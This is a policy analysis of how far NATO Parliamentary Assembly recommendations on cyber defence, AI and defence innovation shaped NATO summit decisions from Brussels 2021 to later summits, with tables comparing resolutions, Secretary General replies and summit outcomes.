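# How far NATO Parliamentary Assembly recommendations on technology have shaped NATO summits

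## How the Assembly makes recommendations and how the Secretary General replies

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, founded in 1955, is a consultative body of legislators from NATO's 32 member countries. According to NATO (2024), its purpose is to engage parliamentarians in transatlantic issues and help build parliamentary and public support for Alliance policies. Each year its members adopt policy recommendations to Allied governments. Several recent ones concern artificial intelligence (AI) and other fields that NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies, such as autonomous systems, quantum technology and biotechnology. Allied leaders made decisions on the same subjects at summits from Brussels in 2021 to Ankara in 2026.

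NATO leaders' decisions often match what the legislators asked for. The recommendations may have shaped the decisions, or the legislators, who hear regularly from government representatives and outside experts, may have asked for things that were already on the way. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the Assembly produces a text and what happens to it afterwards, including the written reply from NATO's Secretary General, the Alliance's top civilian official.

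### Who sits in the Assembly

The Assembly and NATO are separate institutions. National governments make NATO's decisions, and the Assembly's views do not legally bind NATO or any government (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2020). Member parliaments and governments fund the Assembly directly, outside NATO's budget.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly has 281 delegates from the 32 Allied countries, according to its *Assembly structure* page. Larger countries send more delegates. In 2021 the United States had 36; France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom had 18 each; and the smallest delegations had three. The Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) bar anyone who holds government office and require each delegation to reflect the political balance of its parliament, so opposition parties take part alongside governing ones. Delegates vote as individuals, and their statements do not commit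 their governments. They can therefore ask for things that a foreign ministry would not, but a majority in the Assembly is a poor guide to what 32 governments would accept.

### From committee to plenary

Five committees do most of the Assembly's substantive work. Technology usually falls to the Science and Technology Committee, which presented Resolution 459 (2019) on cyber defence and Resolution 472 (2021) on arms control. A rapporteur, a member elected by the committee to report on a subject, presents the draft, and the Assembly's secretariat in Brussels does most of the supporting research. Committees discuss draft reports at a spring session and return to them at the annual session in the autumn, where they also produce policy recommendations.

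In committee, a head of delegation or three delegates from three different countries can propose an amendment. The text then goes to the plenary, the meeting of the full Assembly, where an amendment needs either a head of delegation or five sponsors. Both the committee and the plenary decide by a simple majority of the votes cast. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the proposal.

A member can present a declaration directly to the plenary, skipping the committee stage, if the Assembly's President requests it and the Standing Committee approves. The head of each national delegation has one vote in the Standing Committee, which is the Assembly's governing body. Members used this route for texts on the Washington and Hague summits. The texts appear in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024) and *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025).

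Under the Assembly's rules, a "recommendation" is a request to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, and the Assembly expects the Council to reply. A "resolution" states the Assembly's views and can be addressed to governments, parliaments or international organisations. In everyday use, the Assembly calls both kinds of text, and its declarations, policy recommendations. The distinction matters because the Secretary General answers resolutions but is not their main addressee and cannot commit any government to act. Resolution 459, for example, urged "member governments and parliaments" to act.

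After the vote, the Assembly sends its texts to the Secretary General and to national governments and parliaments. According to the Assembly's website, its policy recommendations are not binding, and the Secretary General replies to each in writing. This practice dates from the late 1960s, when NATO was looking for ways to work more closely with the legislators. The Standing Committee is also formally required to pursue implementation "through the North Atlantic Council and by other appropriate methods", and it meets the Council once a year. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg chaired one such meeting on 17 February 2020 (NATO, 2020).

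NATO's *Summit Guide* (2010) describes summits as effectively meetings of the North Atlantic Council at the level of heads of state and government. The Council acts by consensus, so one government can keep a proposal out of a summit declaration even if most legislators in the Assembly, including those from its own country, voted for it.

### Four tests of influence

A recommendation aligns with a NATO decision when the two agree in content, whatever the cause, but it influences the decision only when it makes a difference to it. Four tests help to distinguish influence from alignment.

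- **Timing.** The Assembly adopted its recommendation before NATO took the decision, and ideally before officials had begun to prepare it.
- **Specificity.** The Assembly asked for something definite enough to recognise later. A call to "strengthen" or "continue" something will match almost any outcome.
- **Originality.** No government, expert group or NATO office had already proposed the same thing.
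- **Credit.** The people who took the decision named the Assembly's proposal as a reason for it.

Timing and specificity are fairly easy to check because both depend on published texts. Originality is much harder because it requires evidence that nobody else had the idea first, and governments prepare most NATO decisions in private. Credit is the most direct evidence of the four, but politicians also give it out of courtesy. In a speech published by NATO, Stoltenberg told the Assembly in November 2020 that "Your input will feed into my recommendations for NATO Leaders". He added that he was also consulting youth leaders, civil society and industry. A later statement tying one decision to one proposal would meet the test for credit, but this promise does not, because he made it in advance, to the Assembly itself, and about its input in general.

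### The reply to the 2019 recommendations

The Assembly adopted six resolutions in London on 14 October 2019. In February 2020, NATO issued several pages of comments by the Secretary General, which address each resolution in turn (NATO, 2020). Resolution 459, on cyber security, defence and deterrence, is the most useful here because it sets a deadline for one of its requests. The Assembly asked Allies to adopt a NATO cyberspace doctrine by the end of 2019. A military doctrine is an agreed set of principles for how forces conduct a type of operation.

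The resolution contains eleven lettered requests. Request (c) lists ten areas in which Allies should "redouble their efforts", so counting each area separately gives a total of twenty. The table pairs each lettered request with Stoltenberg's answer. It mentions Article 5, the collective defence clause of NATO's founding treaty.

| Request in Resolution 459 | What Stoltenberg offered in reply | Category |
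|---|---|---|
| (a) Fulfil national cyber commitments, including the Cyber Defence Pledge | The 2016 Pledge and three years of national self-assessments | Existing policy |
| (b) Adopt a NATO cyberspace doctrine by the end of 2019 | Nothing | Passed over |
| (c) Redouble efforts in ten areas, from spending to training | Measures from 2016 to 2019, a yearly exercise, work with industry and the EU | Existing policy |
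| (d) Consider making national cyber capabilities available for NATO operations | A 2018 agreement on how to use them; public offers from nine Allies | Existing policy |
| (e) Signal resolve to deter attacks | The 2014 statement that a cyber attack could lead to Article 5; a February 2019 guide to response options | Existing policy |
| (f) Stay ambiguous about when a cyber attack counts as an armed attack | No comment on the threshold | Passed over |
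| (g) Reduce the risk of escalation and support international norms | Support for work at the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | Existing policy |
| (h) Recognise persistent cyber campaigns as a long-term risk and consult more, also with would-be members | General remarks on growing threats; no added consultations | Passed over |
| (i) Counter such campaigns with a mix of security, defence and deterrence | The 2018 pledge to counter the full spectrum of cyber threats | Existing policy |
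| (j) Attribute attacks in a timely and coordinated way | The 2018 declaration on attribution by individual Allies | Existing policy |
| (k) Refine strategies against hybrid threats | The same 2018 declaration, which covers hybrid campaigns | Existing policy |

On this count, Stoltenberg answered eight requests with existing policy and none with new action, and did not answer three. If the ten parts of (c) are counted separately, the number answered with existing policy rises to seventeen and the other two figures stay the same. Two of the omissions are debatable. Stoltenberg repeated that a cyber attack "could" lead to Article 5, wording that is itself ambiguous, so he may have partly answered (f). His remarks on worsening threats come close to answering the first half of (h). Nothing in the reply addresses the doctrine.

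The omission means that the reply cannot serve as evidence that the request had any effect, although this was the only request in the resolution that could be checked against a date. It does not show that NATO had no doctrine or had rejected the idea, because officials could have been finishing one, or could even have agreed it, when the reply went out.

The dated measures in Stoltenberg's reply come from 2014, 2016, 2018 and February 2019, all before the Assembly voted, so the vote could not have prompted them. The only possible exception is NATO's 2019 Cyber Coalition exercise, for which the reply gives only the year, but NATO holds that exercise every year anyway.

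This result is partly due to how the Assembly worded its requests. In six of the eleven, it asked Allies to fulfil, redouble, maintain or continue something they were already doing. Request (d) includes the words "if not already committed to do so". The Secretary General could offer little new in reply to such requests, and little that happened later could be traced back to them.

### A refusal, and some near misses

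Resolution 454, on NATO's founding values, drew a much clearer response. In its first request, the Assembly asked Allies to consider designating a structure within NATO to monitor and report on the democratic credentials of member and candidate states. The proposal was new and specific, and Stoltenberg politely refused it. Citing the request by its letter, he replied that the UN, the OSCE and the Council of Europe were "well placed to continue to set norms, advocate, monitor and report" on such matters. He did not comment on a related idea in Resolution 457, a centre within NATO to coordinate support for democratic institutions.

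Some actions reported elsewhere in the document did come after the resolutions. In Resolution 458, on Africa, the Assembly asked for closer ties with the African Union, and Stoltenberg reported that NATO and the African Union had signed an updated agreement that November, about a month after the Assembly voted. But international agreements seldom go from proposal to signature in a month, so the negotiations had probably begun before the vote.

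In Resolutions 454 and 457, the Assembly specifically requested an update to the Strategic Concept, the document that sets NATO's overall direction. Allied leaders then agreed in December 2019 to start a "forward-looking reflection process" on NATO's political role, and in 2022 they adopted a new Strategic Concept. But Stoltenberg did not link the reflection process to the Assembly's request. In his reply, he noted only that leaders, "like the Assembly", had stressed NATO's role as a political and military alliance.

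In his comments on Resolution 455, about nuclear deterrence, Stoltenberg wrote that the resolution "echoes" the 2018 and 2019 declarations by Allied leaders, although the 2019 declaration came about seven weeks after the resolution. One verb is weak evidence, but it suggests that the drafters in Brussels assumed ideas pass from Allied leaders to the Assembly.

In one passage, the Secretary General did report that NATO had used the Assembly's work. NATO's public diplomacy staff had consulted an Assembly working group about the results of the Assembly's own survey on how schools teach about NATO. So the Assembly's work can reach NATO officials and be useful to them, though in this case the Assembly provided information, not a recommendation.

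### The reply to the 2011 cyber resolution

An older exchange on the same subject allows a comparison. In October 2011 the Assembly adopted Resolution 387 on cyber security, with eight requests to governments and parliaments and a separate list of six to "relevant NATO bodies". The second list makes this a fairer test of the reply procedure than Resolution 459, because the Secretary General is the obvious person to answer for NATO's own bodies. The first request on that list was for NATO's Computer Incident Response Capability, which handles attacks on the Alliance's networks, to be fully operational by the end of 2012.

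The Secretary General's reply to Resolution 459, in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Comments of the Secretary General of NATO* (2012), is three paragraphs long, while the resolution has eleven. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then Secretary General, welcomed the resolution and pointed to NATO's revised cyber defence policy and its action plan, which Allies had adopted in June 2011. The Assembly had already asked for their swift implementation in the resolution. Rasmussen did not mention the incident response capability or its deadline, and he gave most of the other requests a general phrase or no answer.

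In both exchanges, the Secretary General did not address the one request that had a deadline. Two cases eight years apart are too few to establish a habit, but there is a plausible reason for the omission. Commenting on a deadline means either accepting it or explaining why NATO will miss it, and a Secretary General who answers to a consensus body has good reason to avoid doing either in public. The same set of comments was also noncommittal about the Assembly's proposal, in Resolution 389, that the Secretary General form three task forces on defence spending and procurement. The response was that NATO had "duly taken note" of the idea.

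### What a reply can prove

The replies are better evidence against influence than for it. If the Secretary General answers a request by citing a measure that is older than the request, the request did not cause the measure. If the Secretary General declines a proposal, as with the monitoring of democracy, the proposal had not succeeded by then. A reply that welcomes a resolution is weak evidence of influence, since Stoltenberg and Rasmussen welcomed resolutions whether or not they had anything to offer in return. To prove influence, the Secretary General would have to name a decision and say that the Assembly's request had helped bring it about. Neither of the two cyber replies contains such a statement.

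Replies also come early, with the two known ones dating from January and February, three to four months after the votes. They will not show whether Allies take up an idea at a summit two years later, or whether a government acts at home because its own legislators pressed for it. National parliaments do receive the recommendations, and those of 2024 and 2025, for instance, are on the Dutch government's official publications site.

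Replies to resolutions from 2020 onwards are hard to find. Web searches found none to Resolutions 465 (2020), 472 (2021), 493 (2024), 495 (2024) or 503 (2025), although no search targeted the last of these specifically. All five replies may be in the Assembly's own archive, which the searches did not cover. The replies of 2012 and 2020 are public because the Danish parliament put them on its website. Its document list, Folketinget's *NATO's Parlamentariske Forsamling (NPA) alm. del bilag*, includes the 2024 recommendations, but no entry from June 2023 to mid-January 2025 is titled as a reply. Five of these entries are internal documents without a descriptive title, and a reply to the 2024 texts would probably have arrived after the last of these entries. For the summits since 2021, any argument for or against the Assembly's influence must therefore rely mainly on the order and wording of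 the texts.

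## The Brussels summit of 2021 and the origins of NATO's innovation programmes

On 14 June 2021 the leaders of NATO's then 30 member countries met in Brussels and agreed to create two programmes for technology companies: the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) and the NATO Innovation Fund. Seven months earlier, the Assembly had asked Allied governments to invest more in defence technology and to look into seed capital for start-ups. The Assembly could therefore have influenced the decision, but judging whether it did requires knowing exactly what it requested and who else was proposing the same things.

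### What leaders agreed

An accelerator helps young companies turn an idea into a product, usually with money, advice and contacts. DIANA does this for technologies that have both civil and military uses. The NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups working on such technologies, and NATO now puts the fund's size at €1 billion.

*NATO 2021 Brussels Summit* (2021), a brief by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's staff, lists a third decision, a strategy on emerging and disruptive technologies. Under it, Allies would identify and adopt new technologies, keep their forces able to operate together, safeguard sensitive technologies, respond to what rivals were developing, and work more with companies and universities. Leaders also promised to follow "principles of responsible use, in accordance with international law", although NATO did not publish principles for AI until October. For the first time,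 they listed the malicious use of these technologies as a threat to the Alliance.

All of this was part of NATO 2030, a reform agenda with eight priorities, including technology. In December 2019, leaders had asked Stoltenberg to run a reflection process, and the agenda grew out of it.

### What the Assembly had asked for

Assembly members had been warning for several years that technology was changing faster and that NATO had to keep its military edge, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Annual Presidential Report* for 2020. In a committee report on urban warfare that year, the French member Philippe Michel-Kleisbauer went further, urging Allies to find common approaches to the ethical and legal questions raised by military AI and autonomous systems. According to the Assembly's summary of the report, this could lead to binding international standards.

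Leona Alleslev, a Canadian member, wrote the other report, on defence innovation. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation* (2020), she presented her draft to an online meeting of 38 parliamentarians on 17 September 2020 and warned that NATO's technological edge was eroding rapidly, which she blamed partly on reduced funding. She wrote that Allies together were still "second-to-none in research and technology" but needed better ways to draw on their institutes, companies and scientists.

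Alleslev was much less hopeful than Michel-Kleisbauer about rules for AI. When a Lithuanian colleague raised the subject in committee that November, she replied that AI offered more opportunities than risks and that it was naive to expect a treaty to keep it out of conflicts. The German delegation's report on the session, *66. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), records the exchange.

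On 23 November 2020 the plenary adopted two relevant recommendations. Assembly President Attila Mesterházy of Hungary presented Declaration 460, the Assembly's main contribution to NATO 2030. On technology, the Assembly urged Allies "to step up investment and Allied collaboration in defence science, technology, research and development", a request so broad that almost any later decision on technology would satisfy it.

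Resolution 465, which Alleslev wrote alongside her report, is far more detailed. It contains eleven requests to governments and parliaments, and four of them resemble something that leaders agreed in Brussels:

- **Request (d):** promote focal points for defence innovation, both nationally and jointly with other Allies, where think tanks, scientists, experts and start-ups can develop new technologies together.
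- **Request (f):** bring in more companies from outside the defence sector, including small start-ups, by making government contracts easier to win, cutting bureaucracy and ensuring reliable returns.
- **Request (g):** improve NATO's innovation agenda through more strategic planning and a greater tolerance of risk, and in particular by examining financial instruments, including seed capital for start-ups.
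- **Request (j):** develop a common approach to export controls on sensitive technologies, and coordinate better on screening investments and protecting intellectual property.

In the other seven, the Assembly asked Allies to maintain their defence budgets despite the pandemic, recommit to spending 2% of GDP on defence, give more weight to biotechnology, accept that some projects will fail, measure defence innovation, use civilian innovation, and report on the age and gender balance among NATO's scientific experts.

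The Assembly therefore did not ask for an accelerator, a common fund or an AI strategy, and Resolution 465 does not mention AI. Request (d) is the nearest thing to DIANA. How near depends on the word *Innovationsschwerpunkte* in the German text, which could mean physical hubs or merely areas of focus. Request (g) is closer to the Innovation Fund, but it asked Allies only to examine seed capital and did not specify who would provide the money. Either a study or a set of national schemes would have met the request.

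At the same session, on 20 November, the space scientist Stamatios Krimigis presented a bolder idea to a joint meeting of the Science and Technology Committee and the Economics and Security Committee. According to the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association, he recommended a European equivalent of DARPA, the US agency that funds high-risk military research. The Assembly did not propose any new agency in Resolution 465.

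### Who else was proposing the same things

NATO's own officials and advisers were working on these questions throughout 2020. In July the Alliance announced a 12-member advisory group on emerging and disruptive technologies, with members from industry and academia. The group presented recommendations to the Innovation Board, a committee of NATO's senior leadership, on 28 September. According to NATO (2020), the group suggested that the Alliance reconsider how it deals with companies outside the defence sector and stressed the need for strong ethical principles. Both themes reappeared at the Brussels summit.

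The advisers spoke eight weeks before the Assembly voted, but eleven days after Alleslev had presented her draft. It is hard to say who was first, and the order probably does not matter, because by 2020 the idea that armed forces should buy more from technology start-ups was common in defence policy. The advisers and the legislators could have picked it up independently.

The overlap is even closer with the remarks of Rob Murray, NATO's head of innovation, who addressed the Science and Technology Committee on 21 November, two days before the plenary vote. He said Allies needed to digitise and share their data, develop common standards, invest in people and education, and find "creative financing mechanisms". According to the Deutscher Bundestag, he argued in the discussion that private companies had to be involved because the market would be too small if only the state invested. Much the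 same reasoning supports a fund for dual-use start-ups.

Murray also told the committee that Allies were in a race to adopt technology more than to develop it. The opening paragraphs of Resolution 465 similarly state that the Alliance is in a race to adopt technology, and that the most flexible organisations may win it rather than those with the best technology. Alleslev may have taken this idea from NATO officials while researching her report, or Murray, who began his talk by referring to her draft resolution, may equally have picked up her language. The legislators and the NATO staff responsible for innovation were already talking before the Assembly voted, so it is very difficult to credit either side with the idea.

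A third contribution came from the Reflection Group, ten independent experts whom Stoltenberg had appointed in April 2020 to advise him on NATO 2030. They completed their report on 25 November, two days after the Assembly's vote, and it came out on 1 December with 138 recommendations, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO 2030 Report of the NATO Group of Experts* (2020). The experts suggested that NATO consider a North Atlantic equivalent of DARPA or of the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint defence research. DARPA mostly pays for research, while DIANA supports start-ups, but the proposal for a new NATO body to promote innovation is still closer to what leaders created than anything in Resolution 465. The experts also urged Allies to agree to NATO's implementation strategy on emerging and disruptive technologies as soon as possible, which strongly suggests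 that the strategy was already in preparation.

The Assembly might have influenced leaders indirectly, through this group. Its representatives had met the experts, and its draft texts, though not the final ones, came in time for the group's report. The Assembly later wrote that the experts had incorporated "a significant number of recommendations" from it. It gave four examples, none of which concerns technology: updating the Strategic Concept, a centre for democratic resilience, a common strategy on China and a NATO scholarship. In a brief of December 2020, the Assembly's staff marked the expert recommendations that "are inspired by, or align with" the Assembly's own. This wording does not distinguish recommendations that the Assembly influenced from those that merely agreed with its own.

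### What Stoltenberg promised, and what ministers discussed

Stoltenberg addressed the Assembly on 23 November, before it voted on the resolutions, and promised that its input would feed into his recommendations to leaders. Gerald Connolly, the American congressman about to become the Assembly's President, then told him that the Assembly needed a seat at the table. Stoltenberg answered that it had already played an important role in NATO 2030 by submitting ideas, proposals and a survey of its members.

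He also made clear that technology would be on his agenda, saying "We need to do more on technology" in reply to another American member, Michael Turner, according to NATO's transcript. His reason was that China was modernising its forces and investing in technologies such as AI. He did not mention Alleslev's report or the draft resolution, although both were before the Assembly that week and he was speaking to the people who had written them.

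Allied defence ministers considered Stoltenberg's NATO 2030 proposals in February 2021, and foreign ministers did so on 23 and 24 March. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Foreign Ministers’ Meeting, 23-24 March 2021* (2021) describes the technology proposal in a single line, as maintaining NATO's edge and fostering transatlantic cooperation. It does not mention the accelerator or the fund. The proposals may still have included them, since the Assembly's staff were condensing a long agenda, but officials and governments evidently did the important work of turning a general aim into two programmes in private. The brief also notes that Stoltenberg had acknowledged the Assembly's contribution at a press conference, but it does not connect his thanks to any particular proposal.

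### Applying the four tests

The table applies the tests of timing, specificity, originality and credit to the four technology decisions.

| Decision in June 2021 | Timing | Specificity | Originality | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIANA | Seven months after Resolution 465, though officials may already have started | Weak: focal points and easier contracts, but no accelerator | Doubtful: two expert groups had related ideas that autumn | General thanks only |
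| NATO Innovation Fund | The same | Partial: seed capital, but only as something to examine | Doubtful: NATO's head of innovation also wanted new forms of finance | General thanks only |
| Strategy on emerging and disruptive technologies | Fails: a strategy was apparently in preparation before the vote | Weak: "more strategic" planning and common export controls | Fails | General thanks only |
| Principles of responsible use | Fails: a committee report raised AI ethics, but neither 2020 text asked for principles | Fails | Doubtful: NATO's advisers called for ethical principles in September 2020 | General thanks only |

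The fund is the best candidate for Assembly influence. Resolution 465 came first, and seed capital for start-ups is a specific enough idea to recognise later. The vote could also plausibly have helped officials argue for the fund. National parliaments approve public spending, and some finance ministries may have been wary of putting taxpayers' money into young companies that often fail. An official could have pointed out that legislators from across the Alliance had already endorsed exploring the idea and had asked governments to tolerate more risk. A summit declaration might show no sign of such help.

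However, there is no evidence that this happened, and Murray's talk gives good reason to think that NATO staff would have sought new financing without any resolution. A preparatory paper that cites Resolution 465 could settle the question, as could an account by someone who negotiated the fund, or perhaps the Secretary General's missing reply to the 2020 resolutions.

The Assembly's staff claimed very little influence. In their brief on the summit, they wrote that the summit declaration was "in keeping with" the Assembly's "long-standing warnings" about the speed of technological change. They quoted the general request in Declaration 460, added that Resolution 465 dealt with defence innovation, and concluded that the decisions would "bode well if fully and swiftly implemented". They did not mention that the fund resembled the request about seed capital, although this was their best argument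 for the Assembly's influence.

This restraint is informative because the staff had an obvious interest in showing that the Assembly mattered. They also reported failures. On resilience, for example, they noted that leaders had not specifically addressed future pandemics or the capacity of the defence industry, two key themes of the 2020 recommendations.

Leaders were bolder about cyber attacks, recognising for the first time that a series of malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack. They also promised more political consultation on cyber activities. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly said their language "lives up to Assembly calls on persistent cyber campaigns", referring to its Resolution 459 of 2019. Stoltenberg had largely passed over that request, which included more consultation among Allies, when he replied to the resolution sixteen months before the summit.

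This is a closer match than any of the technology decisions, and it shows that a summit decision can correspond to an earlier request that the Secretary General had not really answered. The match is not exact, because the Assembly had not asked leaders to tie cumulative attacks to the collective defence clause, which was the most important part of what they agreed. The brief also contains no evidence that leaders acted because of the resolution rather than the cyber attacks of the intervening months.

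### Resolution 472 and the first AI strategy

On 11 October 2021 the Assembly adopted Resolution 472, on arms control. It asked Allies "to jointly explore preliminary rules-of-the-road, standards, and norms" for the worldwide use of new technologies in military systems. The full text is in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Reviving Arms Control in a Dynamic Strategic Environment* (2021). On 22 October NATO released its first AI strategy, which contained six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence:

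- **Lawfulness:** Allies will develop and use AI in line with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** humans remain answerable for what AI systems do.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and review how a system works.
- **Reliability:** systems have defined uses, and Allies test their safety and security for those uses.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.
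- **Bias mitigation:** Allies take steps to reduce unfair bias in AI systems and their data.

Eleven days was far too short for 30 governments to draft a strategy in response to the resolution and agree on it by consensus. Leaders had already committed themselves to principles of responsible use in June, four months before the resolution. On 27 September, two weeks before the resolution, NATO's Deputy Secretary General said that the Alliance would set the standard for the ethical use of new technologies, according to a list of news items compiled by NATO.

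The two texts also have different purposes. In Resolution 472 the Assembly wanted global rules to stop new weapons from upsetting the strategic balance with countries such as Russia and China. NATO's six principles apply to the Allies' own use of AI and do not require talks with either country. Michel-Kleisbauer's 2020 report is a closer forerunner of the principles because he asked Allies to find a common approach among themselves. However, NATO's advisory group was also calling for ethical principles that year.

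In another part of Resolution 472, the Assembly asked for more research funding, especially for seven technologies: AI, data and computing, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. It took this list from NATO's own strategy on emerging and disruptive technologies, which it named in the request.

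## From Madrid 2022 to Ankara 2026

By the end of 2021, NATO had an AI strategy, principles for using AI responsibly, and plans for two start-up programmes. Much of what the Assembly recommended on technology over the next five years built on these, so its requests for things NATO did not yet have are the most useful to follow.

### Madrid 2022: the 21 recommendations

Allied leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept at their Madrid summit on 29 and 30 June 2022. The Assembly had contributed 21 recommendations while NATO was preparing the document. Its Standing Committee had approved them unanimously on 22 February, two days before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

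*2022 NATO Strategic Concept & Assembly Recommendations* (2022), written by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's staff in September, compares the Strategic Concept with each recommendation. It gives no overall score, but its wording allows a rough count. The table counts a recommendation as partly met if the staff named something that was missing.

| Result | Number | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
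| Met | 16 | Democratic values (1), consultations (5), rules-based order (6), use of partnerships (7), open door to new members (8), women, peace and security (9), deterrence and defence (10), nuclear deterrence (11), Russia (12), terrorism (13), China (14), climate change (16), reform of partnerships (17), the EU (18), crisis management (19), innovation (21) |
| Partly met | 4 | Transatlantic bond (3), consensus (4), resilience (15), defence spending (20) |
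| Not met | 1 | Democratic resilience centre (2) |

Two of the sixteen counted as met are debatable. On deterrence, the staff wrote that the Strategic Concept "comes close to" a later Assembly call for permanent deployments in the east. On Russia, the Assembly first recommended combining deterrence with dialogue but changed its position after the invasion, and the staff compared the Strategic Concept with the newer position. Counting both as partly met gives 14 met, six partly met and one not met.

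Both counts are high, but they measure alignment rather than influence. Several recommendations asked leaders to reaffirm long-standing NATO policies, such as nuclear deterrence and the open door, which they would almost certainly have done anyway. The one recommendation they left out entirely would have required a new institution.

Recommendation 21 was to promote innovation and invest more in emerging and disruptive technologies. The staff considered it incorporated. As evidence, they quoted the Strategic Concept's statement that "Technological primacy increasingly influences success on the battlefield", an observation that doesn't commit anyone to spending. They also cited the establishment of DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund, and a promise to speed up NATO's digital transformation.

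Leaders had agreed to create both programmes in June 2021, eight months before the Assembly made its recommendation. The recommendation may have been a welcome endorsement, but it cannot have been the reason they created either programme. In Madrid they launched the fund, which is to invest its money over 15 years, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Madrid Summit* (2022).

The other match on technology comes under recommendation 6, on the rules-based international order. The staff noted that NATO had committed itself, as the Assembly had urged, to "principles of responsible use that reflect our democratic values and human rights". NATO's principles also date from 2021, but in Madrid leaders tied responsible use to democratic values, whereas in Brussels they had tied it to international law. Putting democratic values at the heart of the Strategic Concept was one of the Assembly's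 two priorities for the document. If the Assembly influenced Madrid's language on technology, it was probably here. However, governments had their own reasons to stress democratic values four months into Russia's war, and the staff did not quote the Assembly's original request, so its wording cannot be compared with NATO's.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly updated its requests on 30 May 2022 in two declarations on Russia and Ukraine, which appear in its *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2022* (2022). Neither mentions AI or innovation. The closest request to either, in Declaration 473, was to step up efforts against Russian cyber threats. Leaders decided in Madrid to build a virtual rapid response capability for serious cyber incidents, but the request is too general to explain that decision.

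The Assembly returned to cyber security in November with Resolution 475. Its first request was for Allies to swiftly implement policies they had already agreed, including the new Strategic Concept.

### Vilnius 2023: a delayed match on spending

The Assembly had asked NATO leaders to make the alliance's spending guidelines (2% of GDP on defence and 20% of defence budgets on major equipment) a long-term minimum. In Madrid, leaders put off the decision until 2023. At the Vilnius summit that year, they came closer to meeting the request when they renewed the pledge and made an enduring commitment to spend at least 2% of GDP on defence.

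A recommendation can therefore fail at one summit and match the result of the next. Such a match is weak evidence of influence, because the guidelines came from a pledge that governments had made in 2014, and leaders had scheduled the Vilnius decision themselves. It is also of little use in judging the Assembly's effect on the AI part of the Vilnius summit, which would require comparing the Assembly's spring 2023 recommendations with the summit declaration.

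The Assembly later based new requests on the Vilnius decisions. In 2024 it asked leaders to make full use of the Defence Production Action Plan agreed there, and asked governments to fund military technology in line with the renewed pledge.

### Washington 2024: AI requests after the summit

On 27 May 2024, six weeks before the Washington summit, the Assembly adopted Declaration 490, with 18 lettered requests to Allied leaders. Only one, a longer item on defence spending, dealt directly with technology. It included a call to "Ensure investment in R&D is appropriately funded". The declaration does not mention AI.

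The commitments leaders made in July were far too detailed to have come from half a line about research funding. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Washington Summit* (2024), they promised to implement a revised AI strategy and new strategies on quantum technology and biotechnology, promote the principles of responsible use, and build on DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. They also agreed with Ukraine on a roadmap for cooperation in innovation.

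The Assembly's staff seem to have recognised the problem. In their brief on the summit, they cited Declaration 490 on Russia, deterrence, defence spending, the defence industry, resilience and counterterrorism. On technology, they wrote only that the leaders' language was "in line with recent NATO PA language and recommendations in reports and resolutions". They used almost the same phrase for China, the southern neighbourhood, climate change, and women, peace and security. Because they named no text, readers cannot check which recommendation they meant.

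Resolution 465 of 2020 is one possible influence, because in it the Assembly asked Allies to give more weight to biotechnology. But it did not ask for a strategy, and biotechnology was already one of NATO's own priorities by 2021.

Citing a specific declaration can still give the Assembly too much credit. The staff noted that Declaration 489, on Ukraine, had called for a joint NATO-Ukraine centre for analysis, training and education, which leaders advanced in Washington. But the same declaration welcomed the centre's "planned establishment", so the Assembly was supporting an existing plan.

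The Assembly's detailed recommendations on technology came on 25 November, more than four months after the Washington summit. In the opening paragraphs of Resolution 495, on military AI, the Assembly welcomed the revised strategy and reaffirmed NATO's principles of responsible use, so it was clearly responding to NATO policy. The table compares the resolution's ten requests with that policy, as described in the resolution and in the staff's brief on the summit.

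| Request in Resolution 495 | Nearest NATO policy at the time | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Advance joint work on AI while staying aware of ethical and legal problems | The revised AI strategy and the principles of responsible use | Existing policy |
| (b) Develop and enforce joint standards, and deal with mismatched data and poorly integrated systems | A Washington pledge on NATO standards and interoperability | Partly new |
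| (c) Invest in companies and research on AI, and assess the risks of using civilian products | DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund | Partly new |
| (d) Raise public awareness of AI's role in the armed forces | No clear counterpart | New |
| (e) Create a coherent framework so that ethical and legal guidelines take effect on the ground | The principles of responsible use | Partly new |
| (f) Ensure that every Ally reaches a minimum level of AI adaptation, and consider how smaller Allies can contribute | No clear counterpart | New |
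| (g) Build on existing approaches to regulating military AI | The principles of responsible use | Existing policy |
| (h) Involve military, civilian and regulatory representatives in ethical oversight, and favour start-ups that follow NATO's principles | NATO's Data and AI Review Board and the principle of reducing bias | Partly new |
| (i) Hold a structured dialogue with the EU to keep the two institutions' AI documents aligned | General cooperation with the EU | Partly new |
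| (j) Continue to support universal norms for military AI | The promise to promote responsible use | Existing policy |

The request for a minimum level in every Ally is the best one to check against later summits. It is specific, so a summit commitment to such a minimum would be easy to recognise. It would also affect the Allies unequally, because those with small armed forces would have the most to do.

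The Assembly made its boldest statement in the resolution's opening paragraphs, where it reaffirmed the need for an international convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Leona Alleslev, who wrote Resolution 465, had been sceptical of such treaties four years earlier. In its requests, however, the Assembly asked governments only to support "norms and standards", which a government opposed to a treaty could readily accept.

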